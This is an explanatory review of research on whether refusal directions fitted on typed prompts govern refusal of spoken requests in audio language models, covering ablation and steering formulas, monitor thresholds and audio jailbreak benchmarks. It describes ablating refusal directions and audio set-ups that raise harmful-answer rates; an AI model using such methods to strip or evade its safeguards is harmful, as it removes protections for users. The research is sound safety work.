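# Whether refusal directions learned from text carry over to spoken requests

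## Refusal directions and how audio language models take in speech

Developers train chat models to decline certain requests, such as those for bomb-making instructions. The underlying large language model is a network that predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Safety training uses examples of refusals to teach the model to open its replies to dangerous requests with phrases such as "I'm sorry", while still answering harmless questions. In 2024, researchers traced much of this behaviour to a single measurable feature of the network's internal state, called the refusal direction.

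An audio language model takes sound as input and answers in text or speech. Its developers usually attach an audio front end to an existing text model, called the backbone, which learned to refuse from typed examples. Researchers have also mostly used typed prompts to measure refusal directions. If those directions also govern refusal of spoken requests, people who audit or repair voice assistants might be able to use the methods that already exist for text. Most of the experiments use open models of 3 to 9 billion parameters and synthetic speech, so their results may not hold for larger commercial systems or recorded human voices.

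### From sound to the first word of the reply

*Towards General Auditory Intelligence*, a survey by Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025), describes a standard design with three parts. An audio encoder turns the waveform into a sequence of vectors. A projector, or adapter, maps those vectors into the input space of the backbone language model. The backbone processes them together with any text and produces the answer.

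Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, an open model from Alibaba's Qwen Team, is used throughout the research on spoken refusal. The *Qwen2.5-Omni Technical Report* (2025) describes how it processes speech. The system resamples a recording to 16,000 measurements a second and converts it into a mel-spectrogram, a chart of the sound's energy in 128 frequency bands. Each column of the chart covers 25 milliseconds and starts 10 milliseconds after the one before, so a five-second request produces about 500 columns. The encoder, which began as the encoder of OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper, compresses them to one vector for roughly every 40 milliseconds. The backbone therefore receives about 125 vectors for a request that might take fifteen tokens if typed.

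Models compress speech by very different amounts. *Stride-k Subsampling* (2026) reports that Qwen2-Audio and Audio Flamingo 3 pad the input to a fixed length and pass on 750 vectors, while LLaMA-Omni2 joins encoder frames in groups of five and passes on 300. In the newer model described in the *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026), each vector covers 160 milliseconds, so the five-second request becomes about 31 vectors.

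*Closing the Gap Between Text and Speech Understanding in LLMs* (2025) represents the encoder's output as a table with one row per stretch of sound. The projector, or adapter, converts each row to the width of the backbone's word embeddings, the vectors that stand for typed tokens. The backbone then reads a single sequence whose rows may come from speech or text, and it applies the same weights to both. A speech row need not equal the embedding of any word, as long as the backbone's layers can process it usefully.

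Projectors come in several forms. *MoE Adapter for Large Audio Language Models* (2026) divides them into simple linear projectors, which most current models use, and Q-Formers, small attention modules that condense the audio into a set of learned summary vectors. *Where Does the Sound Go?* (2026) uses a four-layer transformer instead. The five models in the main causal study of spoken refusal, by Foo and Lee (2026), in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, show the spread:

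| Model | Backbone | Link between audio and backbone |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | Qwen2.5, 28 layers | Projector |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | Qwen2.5-7B, 28 layers | Projector, with a different Whisper variant as encoder |
| Voxtral-Mini-3B | Ministral, 30 layers | Adapter that shortens the sequence fourfold |
| Ultravox v0.4.1 | Llama 3.1, 32 layers | Projector |
| DeSTA2.5 | Llama 3.1, 32 layers, frozen | Q-Former, plus a written transcript of the speech |

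Any comparison should treat DeSTA2.5 separately, because its backbone receives the words of the request as text alongside the audio vectors. Its refusals may therefore depend little on the sound.

Inside the backbone, each position in the sequence has a vector, called its activation, and each layer adds to that vector. Attention, one part of each layer, copies information between positions, which is how the content of the audio vectors reaches later positions. The chat template, a short run of fixed text tokens, follows the last audio vector and marks the end of the user's turn and the start of the model's. The final layer uses the activation at the last template token to compute a score for every token in the vocabulary, and those scores determine the first word of the reply.

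The template is the same for a typed and a spoken request. That makes its last token the natural place to compare them, since both versions end on an identical token however different the sequences before it are. Foo and Lee take their measurements there. They also reduce the model's lean towards refusal to one number, the refusal margin:

G = log P(refusal openers) − log P(compliance openers)

P is the total probability of a fixed list of first tokens. "I'm", "Sorry" and "Unfortunately" are on the refusal list, and "Sure", "Here" and "Certainly" are on the compliance list. A margin of zero means refusal and compliance openers are equally likely, and a margin of 3 means a refusal opener is about 20 times as likely. The margin is only a proxy for behaviour, because a reply can open with "Sure" and then contain nothing harmful.

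### Why refusal of speech comes from text

The order of training explains why developers do not have to teach refusal again for sound. The Qwen Team started Qwen2.5-Omni from the weights of the text model Qwen2.5 and froze them. It then trained the adapters, followed by the encoders, on pairs of audio and text. While the backbone is frozen, training can improve the model's answers only by changing the front end's output, so it pushes the front end towards vectors that the existing layers already handle as language. If the vectors for a spoken request are close enough to those for its typed version, whatever produces refusal in the backbone should respond to them too.

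How far an audio model's refusals can be called inherited from its text model depends on its later training. DeSTA2.5 never changes its backbone, so any refusal must use mechanisms from the text model. The case is less clear for Qwen2.5-Omni. Its second training stage unfroze all parameters and used data that included a further 300 billion tokens of audio, and its post-training mixed typed dialogues with spoken and visual ones. The *Qwen2.5-Omni Technical Report* mentions no audio-specific safety stage in its account of this training. Some of the model's refusals may therefore come from the original weights and some from typed dialogues in post-training, but the public description does not show how much each contributed.

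Qwen3.5-Omni's training also includes a more direct way to carry behavior over from text to speech. Its developers found that the model answered spoken queries less well than typed ones. They paired typed and spoken versions of the same query, had the model answer the typed version, and trained it to give that answer to the spoken one. The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* presents this as a way to improve fluency and reasoning. The same procedure would presumably carry refusals over to speech, but the report does not describe a test of this.

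This argument may not apply to Gemini and GPT-4o. Wang and colleagues note that both combine text and audio from pre-training onwards, so we can't assume that either began as a finished text model with an audio front end added later. A model can also lose its refusal behavior after it is built. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports that further training on harmless audio can leave a model able to detect harmful content but no longer refusing it.

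### The refusal direction and its formulas

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) introduced the refusal direction in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through a chat model and recorded the activations. For a given layer and token position, let h be the average activation over the harmful prompts and b the average over the harmless ones. The direction is the difference between the two averages, scaled to length one:

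r = (h − b) / ‖h − b‖

Real activations have thousands of dimensions, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. If h = (5, 2) and b = (1, −1), the difference h − b is (4, 3). Its length is 5, so r = (0.8, 0.6).

Projection measures how far an activation x lies along the direction. It gives one number, the dot product:

a = x · r

An activation of (6, 3) has a projection of 0.8 × 6 + 0.6 × 3 = 6.6. The average projection in the example is 5.2 for harmful prompts and 0.2 for harmless ones.

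Ablation subtracts that component while the model runs and leaves the rest of the activation alone:

x′ = x − (x · r) r

The activation (6, 3) becomes (0.72, −0.96), whose projection on r is zero. Later layers then get no information from its projection on r at that point. Foo and Lee also rescale the result to the activation's original length, so that a change in behaviour cannot be due only to a shorter vector.

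Steering adds a chosen amount k of the direction:

x′ = x + k r

A natural choice for k is the distance between the two averages (5 in the example), because it moves the average harmless activation onto the average harmful one.

If ablation stops a model's refusals, they depended on the component along the refusal direction. If steering makes the model refuse a request for a cake recipe, adding that component is enough to cause refusal. Arditi and colleagues found both effects in 13 open chat models of 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, using one direction for each model. They chose the direction at one layer and removed it at every layer, which tests whether the model can still refuse without it. Foo and Lee remove it at one layer at a time, which shows where the refusal margin depends on it.

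The name "refusal direction" is more specific than the method justifies. The direction is a difference of averages, so it contains everything that distinguishes the two sets of prompts, including the harm, the refusal that follows, the topics and the phrasing. Arditi and colleagues left open whether their direction stood for refusal or for something like "harm" or "danger". Foo and Lee call theirs "refusal-linked", partly because their harmful prompts were natural commands while their benign ones came from templates.

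### Harmfulness and refusal as separate signals

A refused harmful prompt differs from an answered harmless one in both the content of the request and the model's response to it. To separate the two, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, collected harmful instructions that a model mistakenly accepted and harmless ones that it mistakenly refused. They then checked whether the model's internal representations of each kind of mistake were more like those of refused harmful prompts or answered harmless ones. The models came from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 families.

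Whether the activations grouped requests by content or by the model's behaviour depended on the token position. At the last token of the instruction, harmful prompts that the model had accepted lay close to other harmful prompts, so the grouping followed content. At the last token of the template, the same prompts lay among the harmless ones that the model had answered, so it followed behaviour. Zhao and colleagues reported in a conference presentation that, for Llama 2, the directions obtained at these two positions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1. Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors scaled to length one, and it is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

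Steering along either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction made models refuse harmless requests, so that test could not show that the two had different functions. Zhao and colleagues therefore appended a question to each instruction, asking the model to answer "Certainly" or "No" to whether the prompt could cause harm. The model answered "No" for a harmless instruction. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". This suggests that the refusal direction can produce refusals without changing how the model classifies the request.

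A reader on the forum LessWrong objected that "No" in this test answers a question, while a true refusal would decline to answer. Zhao and colleagues replied that the direction's name describes its function, since steering along it makes the model produce tokens that mean refusal, but they acknowledged that the effect may be shallow. The objection also applies to work on speech, because the refusal margin counts first tokens, including "No", and does not by itself separate refusals from negative answers.

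The finding also complicates comparisons between text and speech. The template tokens are the same in both, but the last token of a typed instruction has no exact spoken counterpart. Its closest equivalent is the final audio vector, which covers a fraction of a second and may contain silence. Researchers can therefore compare the refusal signal at matching positions more easily than the harmfulness signal.

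Zhao and colleagues built a detector from the harmfulness signal. On Qwen2, it correctly classified 75% of prompts that used persuasion to get round refusal, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained for the task. *HARC* (2026), a fine-tuning method, is meant to tie the harmfulness and refusal directions together so that an attack cannot easily suppress refusal alone.

### Many directions with one effect

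Later work has also questioned whether refusal has a single direction. According to *Minionese* (2026), Wollschläger and colleagues found in 2025 that there are cones of directions that can each control refusal. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026), Joad, Hawasly and colleagues fitted a separate direction for each of 11 categories of refusal, including hate speech, help with crime, questions too vague to answer and requests that treat the model as a person. They used the chat versions of Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B.

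On Gemma, the directions typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 with one another, and some pairs were nearly at right angles. Yet steering along any of them had much the same effect. Gemma's refusal rate rose to 92–100% on prompts that called for refusal and to 93–100% on benign prompts. The style of refusal varied, with some directions producing safety warnings and others a remark that the model has no body.

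Part of that similarity is a ceiling effect, since models that refuse almost everything have little room to differ. Joad and colleagues also tested weaker steering, and refusal of harmful and benign prompts still rose together, though more slowly for some categories unrelated to safety. The exception was the direction for incomplete requests, which left Qwen-7B's refusal rates roughly unchanged.

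Ablation results were less uniform. Joad and colleagues pooled harmful prompts that the unmodified models had refused, then removed the main safety direction from the models. This undid only 12.5% of the refusals on Qwen, 14.1% on Llama and 1.8% on Gemma. Removing a direction fitted on a mixture of all 11 categories undid 87.1%, 69.5% and 81.1%. Refusals evidently share a component, but a direction from one category captures it poorly. A text-fitted direction may therefore fail on spoken requests because they concern a different kind of harm, and the failure would look like an effect of sound.

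### What "transfer" to speech can mean

Researchers can estimate a refusal direction from typed prompts (text-fitted) or from spoken ones (audio-fitted). The claim that a refusal direction transfers from text to speech can mean three things. Geometric transfer means that the text-fitted and audio-fitted directions point the same way, as measured by cosine similarity. Causal transfer means that ablating or adding the text-fitted direction while the model processes speech changes whether it refuses. Monitoring transfer means that a classifier trained on typed prompts still separates harmful from benign spoken requests, using the threshold it learned from text.

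The two-dimensional example shows how a monitor can fail even when speech and text give the same refusal direction. Typed harmful prompts average 5.2 along r and harmless ones 0.2, so a sensible threshold is halfway between them, at 2.7. Suppose that speech lowers every projection by 3, making the averages 2.2 and −2.8. The audio-fitted direction is still exactly r, because a shift common to both groups cancels when one mean is subtracted from the other. The ranking of requests also stays the same, and so does the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful request scores above a randomly chosen harmless one. But the average harmful request now falls below the threshold, so the monitor classifies it as harmless. Ablation would still remove the whole component along r, so causal transfer could hold even though the monitor fails.

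A monitor can also work when the text-fitted and audio-fitted directions align only partly. If spoken harmful and benign requests lie a distance D apart on average, and θ is the angle between the two directions, the gap along the text-fitted direction is D cos θ. At a cosine of 0.5, half the gap remains, which is enough to separate harmful requests from benign ones only if individual requests vary little around their averages.

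Removing a refusal direction fitted on text can have nearly the same effect on spoken requests as removing one fitted on audio, even when the two directions are not closely aligned. At layer 16 of Qwen2.5-Omni, Foo and Lee measured a cosine of 0.76 between the two directions, an angle of about 40 degrees. When the input was speech, removing the text-fitted direction still had 99% of the effect of removing the audio-fitted one.

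A signal can also be readable without refusal depending on it. At layer 8 of the same model, projections separated harmful from benign speech almost perfectly (AUROC of at least 0.997), so a monitor could use that layer to detect harmful requests. But ablation at that layer alone lowered the refusal margin by only 0.10, about one-seventieth of the effect at layer 16.

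## How often models refuse the same request typed and spoken

Tests from 2024 found that audio language models refused typed and spoken requests at different rates, although the rates should be similar if the models inherit refusal from their text backbones. In a 2026 benchmark, newer models refused plain harmful requests at nearly the same rate in both forms, but other evaluations still find a gap. These studies used different models, posed the requests differently and used different definitions of refusal, so their percentages are hard to compare directly.

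### Early audio models and their backbones

Yang, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *Audio Is the Achilles' Heel*, converted 350 harmful questions on subjects such as fraud and malware to speech with Google's text-to-speech system. They put each question to a model five times, because a model that generates its words partly at random may refuse once and comply the next time. They used Llama Guard 3 to judge whether each reply was harmful, then computed two success rates, counting a harmful reply as a success. The rate by attempt is the share of all 1,750 replies that were harmful. The rate by question is the share of the 350 questions that drew at least one harmful reply in five tries.

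Given only the spoken question, Qwen2-Audio replied harmfully on 10.06% of attempts and at least once on 25.43% of questions. Its backbone, Qwen-7B-Chat, had rates of 2.17% and 8.10% on the typed versions. Qwen2-Audio's failures clustered on certain questions. If every spoken question had carried the same 10% risk on each attempt, about 41% would have drawn at least one harmful reply.

Comparing an audio model with its backbone mixes the effects of sound and extra training. Qwen2-Audio also did worse than the backbone on typed questions, at 6.59% by attempt and 20.95% by question. More than half of the rise by attempt, and about three-quarters of the rise by question, therefore occurred without any sound. Yang and colleagues concluded that multimodal training had diluted the backbone's safety training. Moving the question from text to speech added another 3.5 points by attempt and 4.5 by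 question.

Their best-known figure, an average success rate of 69.14% for open models, is calculated per question and comes from a different set-up, in which each spoken question came with a written line asking for detailed steps. For Qwen2-Audio, that line raised the rate from 25.43% to 56.67%. A similar line around the typed question raised it only from 20.95% to 28.48%. This may be because the model treats the harmless written line as the user's request and the speech as material to work on.

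Two of the other open models, SALMONN-7B and SALMONN-13B, provide little evidence about inherited refusal because their Vicuna backbones had no safety training. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro almost never gave a harmful answer, even to spoken requests, where its rate by question was 1.81%. It also had a separate safety filter, so its refusals may not have come from the language model.

### Newer models on plain harmful requests

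Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared typed and spoken requests more closely in *VoxSafeBench*. The first tier of their benchmark contains requests whose words are harmful, in English and Chinese. Each request appears as text, as clean synthetic speech, and as speech with changes to the speaker's accent, age, gender or emotion and sometimes added background sound. The researchers discarded any clip in which a speech recogniser got more than 5% of the words wrong.

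The table gives the percentage of English requests that each model refused. "Thinking" marks a version that reasons before it answers.

| Model | Typed | Clean speech | Varied speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Audio | 99.4 | 98.5 | 98.2 |
| Mimo-Audio | 93.3 | 94.3 | 93.9 |
| Mimo-Audio, thinking | 94.4 | 95.3 | 95.2 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 98.0 | 98.2 | 98.1 |
| Qwen3-Omni, thinking | 98.6 | 98.4 | 98.1 |
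| GPT-4o-Audio | not available | 97.0 | 97.3 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 89.3 | 92.2 | 91.5 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 82.5 | 92.1 | 92.3 |

Every open model refused more than 91% of requests in both languages and every form. The largest drop in refusal rate from text to speech was 4.4 percentage points, for Gemini-3-Flash on varied Chinese speech. GPT-4o-Audio also refused nearly all spoken requests, but it does not accept text alone, so there is no text-only rate to compare with.

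Gemini-3-Pro refused almost ten percentage points more of the English requests when they were spoken than when they were typed. The benchmark does not isolate the cause. For adversarial prompts, Wang, Liu and colleagues suggest that models give longer, more detailed answers to text and more often give short refusals to speech. The same difference could explain the rise on plain requests.

In the benchmark's private-data requests, users ask the model to repeat, format, check or save credentials such as card numbers and passwords. Across the two languages, Gemini-3-Pro refused 75.9% of these requests when typed but only 21.1% in clean speech. The open models refused few of them in either form, and slightly more in speech. A model can therefore refuse violent or criminal requests equally well in both forms but refuse private-data requests much less often in speech.

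Averages also hide differences between kinds of harm. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) compared spoken requests involving physical, financial, privacy, psychological, sexual and societal harm. The gap between a model's rate of unsafe answers for each kind and its overall rate varied considerably between models. A test built mostly from one category could make a model look much safer or much less safe than a broader test would.

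### Why other evaluations still find a gap

*Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (Aloufi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) found that two audio models were less safe with spoken requests than with typed ones. The researchers gave Qwen2-Audio and Microsoft's Phi-4-Multimodal 1,400 unsafe prompts, both as text and as speech in one synthetic voice. They measured inconsistency as the relative loss of safety when the input changes from text to audio, which was about 31% for Qwen2-Audio and 22% for Phi-4. They give no separate rates for typed prompts, so these figures cannot be converted into percentage points.

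Aloufi and colleagues found that Qwen2-Audio refused 46.21% of spoken prompts and Phi-4 refused 49.97%, far below the rates in *VoxSafeBench*. Much of the difference comes from how refusals are defined. Aloufi and colleagues count only explicit refusals and record harmless replies, such as advice against the plan, separately, while *VoxSafeBench* counts harmless redirections and deflections as refusals. Explicit refusals and harmless replies together make up 88% of Qwen2-Audio's responses and almost 90% of Phi-4's. A refusal direction might well affect explicit refusals and harmless replies differently, since the refusal margin depends only on how a reply opens.

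Mishearing can hide a gap in safety between typed and spoken requests. A model that does not understand a spoken question may give an irrelevant answer, which a judge marks as harmless. Yang and colleagues found that irrelevant replies lowered attack success rates on SALMONN-7B. To avoid this problem, Aloufi and colleagues score only replies that show the model understood the request. This makes a safe score more meaningful, but it excludes the requests the model had most trouble understanding.

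*RedVox* (Savoldi, Papi and colleagues, 2026) labels replies "safe by accident" when they appear safe because the model misunderstood the request. These made up 9.9% of all replies from OpenAI's GPT-realtime-2, which was still the safest of the eight models tested.

*RedVox* also uses recorded human voices, unlike most work in this area. Fifty-two researchers took part, in English, French, German, Italian and Spanish, and about half agreed to have their recordings released. Harmful or controversial answers were most common for speech, making up 10% to 44% of replies depending on the model. These figures don't cleanly compare human speech with text, because the speaker reads out a harmful statement and the request itself follows in writing ("Please tell me how"), so the model never hears the whole request. Almost a third of the released items concern stereotypes, which tend to draw debatable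 answers more than openly harmful ones.

Audio can affect refusal even when it contains no words. Savoldi and colleagues paired typed harmful requests with silence or background noise, and harmful or controversial answers from Voxtral rose by up to 20%. In the earlier tests by Yang and colleagues, adding silence or random noise changed Qwen-Audio's rate by question by as much as 32.58%. Some apparent failures to refuse spoken requests may therefore come simply from having audio vectors in the input.

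Synthetic voices are a weaker explanation for the disagreement. When Wang, Liu and colleagues had three adults record some of their scripts, average results changed by at most 3.2 points. Those scripts came from the second tier of the benchmark, described below, so the check does not cover plainly harmful requests.

Newer models seem to be safer. In the set-up with a written line, Qwen-Audio gave a harmful answer at least once to 77.24% of spoken questions, and its successor Qwen2-Audio did so for 56.67%. Qwen3-Omni, a later model in the same family, refused about 98% of harmful requests in *VoxSafeBench*, and only 3.4% of its replies in *RedVox* were fully unsafe. The tests differ too much to show how large the improvement is, but results from Qwen2-Audio are a poor guide to current models. Model size may also matter. *RedVox* tested a 24-billion-parameter Voxtral, while Foo and Lee studied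 the activations of a 3-billion-parameter one.

The choice of judge also adds uncertainty. Each of these studies used a different language model to label replies. In a check of 50 safety replies, the judge used by Aloufi and colleagues agreed with a human annotator on 68% of the safety labels. The judge in *RedVox* matched human labels more closely, but even the human annotators often disagreed on whether a reply was safe, controversial or unsafe. Differences of a few points between typed and spoken requests are small compared with this uncertainty.

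Developers' documents provide little evidence on whether models refuse typed and spoken requests equally often. Savoldi and colleagues searched the model cards, technical reports and papers for 38 speech models and found a documented safety evaluation for 11. Three more releases discuss safety without naming the languages tested, so at most 14 of the 38 could include this comparison. Microsoft's evaluation of Phi-4-Multimodal covers speech in eight languages, the most in the survey, but the test data are private. In *RedVox*, the same model gave harmful or controversial answers in up to 44% of cases.

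### Harmless words in a risky setting

The second tier of *VoxSafeBench* contains requests that are safe to answer based on the words alone. The risk comes from who is speaking, how they speak or what else is audible. For example, a child asks how to use a power drill, or someone with slurred speech asks for directions to drive home. The researchers checked that each transcript was harmless on its own. They also reminded the models that voices and background sounds might matter, which should have made the task easier.

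A reply counted as safe only if it named the audible cue and then warned the user or declined to answer normally. GPT-4o-Audio answered every child's question as if an adult had asked it. Gemini-3-Pro responded safely to 76.1% of requests in slurred speech, 39.5% of those in a child's voice, and 16.3% of those in an angry voice.

Models often recognized a cue in the speaker's voice but didn't adjust their response. When asked directly whether the speaker was a child or an adult, Qwen3-Omni answered correctly 90.0% of the time, yet it responded safely to only 0.5% of the children's requests. Adding a written statement that the speaker was a child raised Gemini-3-Pro's safe responses from 39.5% to 85.0%. With a written statement that the speaker was angry, however, its safe responses reached only 32.0%. The model seems not to have learned to calm an angry speaker before explaining how to handle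 a sharp knife.

Models can also refuse spoken requests they should answer. *AOR-Bench* (2026) tests whether models refuse speech that sounds harmful on its own when the background audio shows that the situation is legitimate.

A refusal direction fitted to text can't be expected to prevent these failures. Researchers estimate it from prompts that differ in their words, so there is no obvious reason it would respond to a child's voice asking an ordinary question. Separately, tone can change the refusal signal for requests whose words are harmful.

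### Equal refusal rates and shared mechanisms

The near-equal rates in *VoxSafeBench* would be expected if speech and text used the same refusal direction, but other explanations fit them too. An overall rate does not show which requests a model refused. A model that refuses 95% of typed requests and 95% of spoken ones could fail to refuse the same 5% both times, or two entirely different sets, in which case its behaviour would change with the form of the input on 10% of requests.

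A model can also refuse most spoken requests even when its internal refusal signal is much weaker for speech than for text. Suppose a typed request produces a refusal margin of 6 and its spoken version a margin of 3. Refusal openers are then about 400 times as likely as compliance openers for the typed request and 20 times as likely for the spoken one. *VoxSafeBench* has models choose the most likely token at each step, so both replies would normally open with a refusal and the benchmark would record no difference. With a less harmful request, or after fine-tuning that weakens refusal, the same drop of 3 could turn a refusal into an answer.

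Mimo-Audio refused 93.3% of typed English requests and 94.3% of the same requests in clean speech. When asked whether the content was unsafe, however, it answered yes for only 12.3% of the typed requests and 81.0% of the spoken ones. Kimi-Audio also refused nearly everything in both forms, but it answered yes less often for speech (58.5%) than for text (77.4%). Some of these differences may come from how the models handle yes-or-no questions. But they fit Zhao and colleagues' finding that judging a request harmful and refusing it are partly separate, and they mean that equal refusal rates cannot be taken as evidence that a model represents typed and spoken requests in the same way.

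## Where spoken words land in the text model's layers

Several groups have tested whether models represent speech and text alike by giving a model the same sentence in both forms, recording the activations at every layer, and measuring how similar the two sets are. Most of these studies use ordinary questions and instructions, so they give only indirect evidence about refusal.

### Matching a recording to its transcript

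A spoken sentence takes up many more positions in the backbone than its typed version. The simplest way to compare them is to average each version's activations over all positions at each layer, then take the cosine similarity of the two averages. A high value can be misleading because activations in a language model tend to share a large common component, so even unrelated sentences may score highly.

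Verma, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *OMNIGUARD*, correct for this with a universality score, or U-Score. It is the average similarity of matched pairs minus the average similarity of mismatched ones:

U = average cos(tᵢ, sᵢ) − average cos(tᵢ, sⱼ), where i ≠ j

Here tᵢ is the averaged activation for transcript i, and sᵢ is the averaged activation for its recording. If matched pairs score 0.90 at a layer and mismatched pairs score 0.85, the layer's U-Score is only 0.05. A layer with scores of 0.60 and 0.20 has a higher U-Score, 0.40, because each recording there resembles its own transcript much more than the other transcripts.

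Verma and colleagues computed the score for 636 spoken instructions and their transcripts in LLaMA-Omni, a model with 8 billion parameters. The score was highest in layers 20 to 23 of 32 and peaked at layer 21, where they trained a harmfulness classifier. The content of speech best matches the content of text at this layer. The instructions were not chosen for harm, so harmful and harmless requests may differ most at a different layer.

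Averaging also discards word order. Xiang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Modality Gap*, instead matched each text token to the most similar audio vector. The matched vectors were in nearly the same order as the words, with an average rank correlation of 0.85. The audio vectors therefore preserved which part of the sound corresponded to which word, although the models had not been trained to align the two.

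### Speech and text point the same way in deeper layers

Xiang and colleagues built their own audio models so that they could follow alignment during training. They connected Whisper's encoder and a two-layer adapter to four backbones of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, two from the Qwen2.5 family and two from Llama 3. The training data was 1,604 hours of synthetic spoken instructions. They trained two versions of each model, one by updating all the backbone's weights and the other with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and learns small additions to them.

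In every model, the cosine similarity between speech and text rose with depth, and more training raised it at all layers. The straight-line distance between them also grew with depth. Both can happen at once because distance depends on the lengths of the vectors as well as the angle θ between them:

‖s − t‖² = ‖s‖² + ‖t‖² − 2‖s‖‖t‖ cos θ

The distance between two vectors can grow even as their cosine similarity rises, because distance also depends on their lengths. Two vectors of length 1 with a cosine of 0.5 are a distance of 1 apart, while two vectors of length 10 with a cosine of 0.9 are about 4.5 apart. Xiang and colleagues interpret the growing distance as a difference in magnitude that may preserve information specific to speech. The growth could also come from activations getting longer in deeper layers, which would increase the distance even if speech and text vectors had equal lengths.

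Direction seems to matter more than length. When Xiang and colleagues turned the three worst-aligned speech vectors to point the same way as their text counterparts, the LoRA version of Llama 3.1-8B answered 49.19% of a set of spoken questions correctly, up from 45.75%. In the version with all weights trained, however, the same change lowered accuracy from 36.53% to 32.91%. Matching the vectors' lengths rather than their directions reduced accuracy in seven of eight settings. One likely reason length matters less is that each layer rescales activations before using them. Hsu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence*, found that speech activations in Qwen2-Audio could be 45 times as long as text activations before this step, but at most 25% longer after it.

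Better alignment also went with a smaller gap between text and speech scores. Across checkpoints of the LoRA models, average cosine similarity accounted for 75% of the variation in that gap, and a token-by-token version accounted for 81%. For models with all weights trained, cosine similarity accounted for only 39%. However, checkpoints from one training run are not independent. Similarity and spoken performance both improve as training continues, possibly for different reasons.

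In the same experiments, refusal of harmful spoken requests emerged during training. The researchers measured this with AdvBench, a set of harmful requests scored by how many the model refuses. They had filtered the training dialogues for safety, so the model probably saw few harmful requests. The table shows how the LoRA version of Qwen2.5-7B scored on AdvBench as training progressed, with its scores on OpenBookQA, a multiple-choice science test, for comparison.

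| Training steps | Spoken harmful requests refused (%) | Typed harmful requests refused (%) | Spoken science questions correct (%) | Typed science questions correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 67.12 | 99.04 | 27.91 | 87.47 |
| 4,000 | 92.12 | 99.23 | 42.64 | 88.13 |
| 6,000 | 94.81 | 99.04 | 48.13 | 87.25 |

After 2,000 steps, the model refused two-thirds of spoken harmful requests but scored little above the 25% expected by chance on spoken science questions. Refusal may need only the gist of a request, which rough alignment can supply, while choosing between four answers needs the details. But AdvBench contains no harmless requests, so some of these early refusals could have occurred because the model refused speech too readily.

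Alignment does not increase with depth in every measurement. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Modality Reasoning Gap for Speech Large Language Models*, found that speech–text similarity fell with depth in a 7-billion-parameter version of Phi-4-Multimodal. They averaged similarity over the words the model generated while reasoning and excluded the question. Differences in reasoning between the two answers would therefore lower the score even if the model had understood the spoken and written questions equally well.

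### Words reappear inside the backbone

A backbone could bring speech close to text by reconstructing the spoken words. Researchers look for this reconstruction with the logit lens, which applies the model's final scoring step to an intermediate activation to show which tokens score highest.

Sternberg, Maimon and Adi (2026), in *Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text*, applied the same method to models that read speech as discrete units mixed with text tokens. Most audio language models instead use an encoder and projector. In a 3-billion-parameter model based on Llama 3.2, speech activations mostly matched speech units up to layer 2, text tokens from layer 2 to layer 25, and speech units again in the last layers. Although the models were not trained to transcribe speech, the spoken word was among the top ten candidates in at least one layer for 61.9% of words in synthetic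 speech and 71.7% in natural recordings.

In *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, Billa (2026) found that transcripts emerge inside two encoder-based models, Ultravox and Qwen2-Audio. Removing the directions that carried the text made their accuracy collapse, so the models depended on those directions. Billa also compared each model with a two-step system in which Whisper transcribes the speech and the same backbone reads the transcript. When Ultravox and its two-step counterpart both misclassified a news story, they gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time. Qwen2-Audio agreed with its counterpart less often.

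The model could use such an internal transcript to refuse a request whose harm lies entirely in its words. The backbone would apply its ordinary text mechanism to words recovered from the sound, so a direction fitted on text should work. Foo and Lee acknowledge this as a possible explanation for the transfer they measured in Qwen2.5-Omni. If so, transfer might weaken when the model misrecognizes the words in a request, and this mechanism alone would not make refusal respond to a speaker's tone.

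### Similar activations can lead to different answers

Hsu and colleagues tested whether speech whose activations have become similar to those of text also leads to the same answers. They compared four models on spoken and typed versions of two reasoning benchmarks, SpeechMMLU and part of BIG-Bench Hard. They measured similarity one sentence at a time with Centered Kernel Alignment (CKA). For each sentence, they matched audio vectors to text tokens in order, subtracted the average activation from each version, and calculated how similar every position in a version is to every other position in it. CKA is 1 when the two versions have the same pattern of similarities, up to an overall scale, and close to 0 when the patterns have little in common.

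In Qwen2.5-Omni, speech in layers 0 to 9 was not close to any text layer. In layers 10 to 21 it resembled a broad band of text layers, and in layers 22 to 28 several consecutive speech layers often matched the same text layer best. In MiniCPM-o, an open model of similar size, speech and text also aligned in a middle band of layers, whose position depended on the benchmark. The table shows how much accuracy each model lost when questions were spoken.

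| Model | Alignment in middle layers | Loss on SpeechMMLU (points) | Loss on BIG-Bench Hard (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | Clear | 3.25 | 12.8 |
| MiniCPM-o | Clear | 7.02 | 7.7 |
| LLaMA-Omni | Broad, less specific to layers | About 58.8 | About 12.1 |
| Qwen2-Audio | Absent | 43.07 | 2.2 |

Qwen2-Audio had little accuracy to lose on BIG-Bench Hard, so its small loss there is not evidence that alignment is unnecessary. In a follow-up on 300 of those questions, most with two possible answers, it got about half right in speech and fewer in text. The middle band in the first two models still appeared when Hsu and colleagues stopped averaging over audio vectors. When they also removed the token matching, only one of four combinations of model and benchmark met all their criteria, so the shape of the band partly depends on the method.

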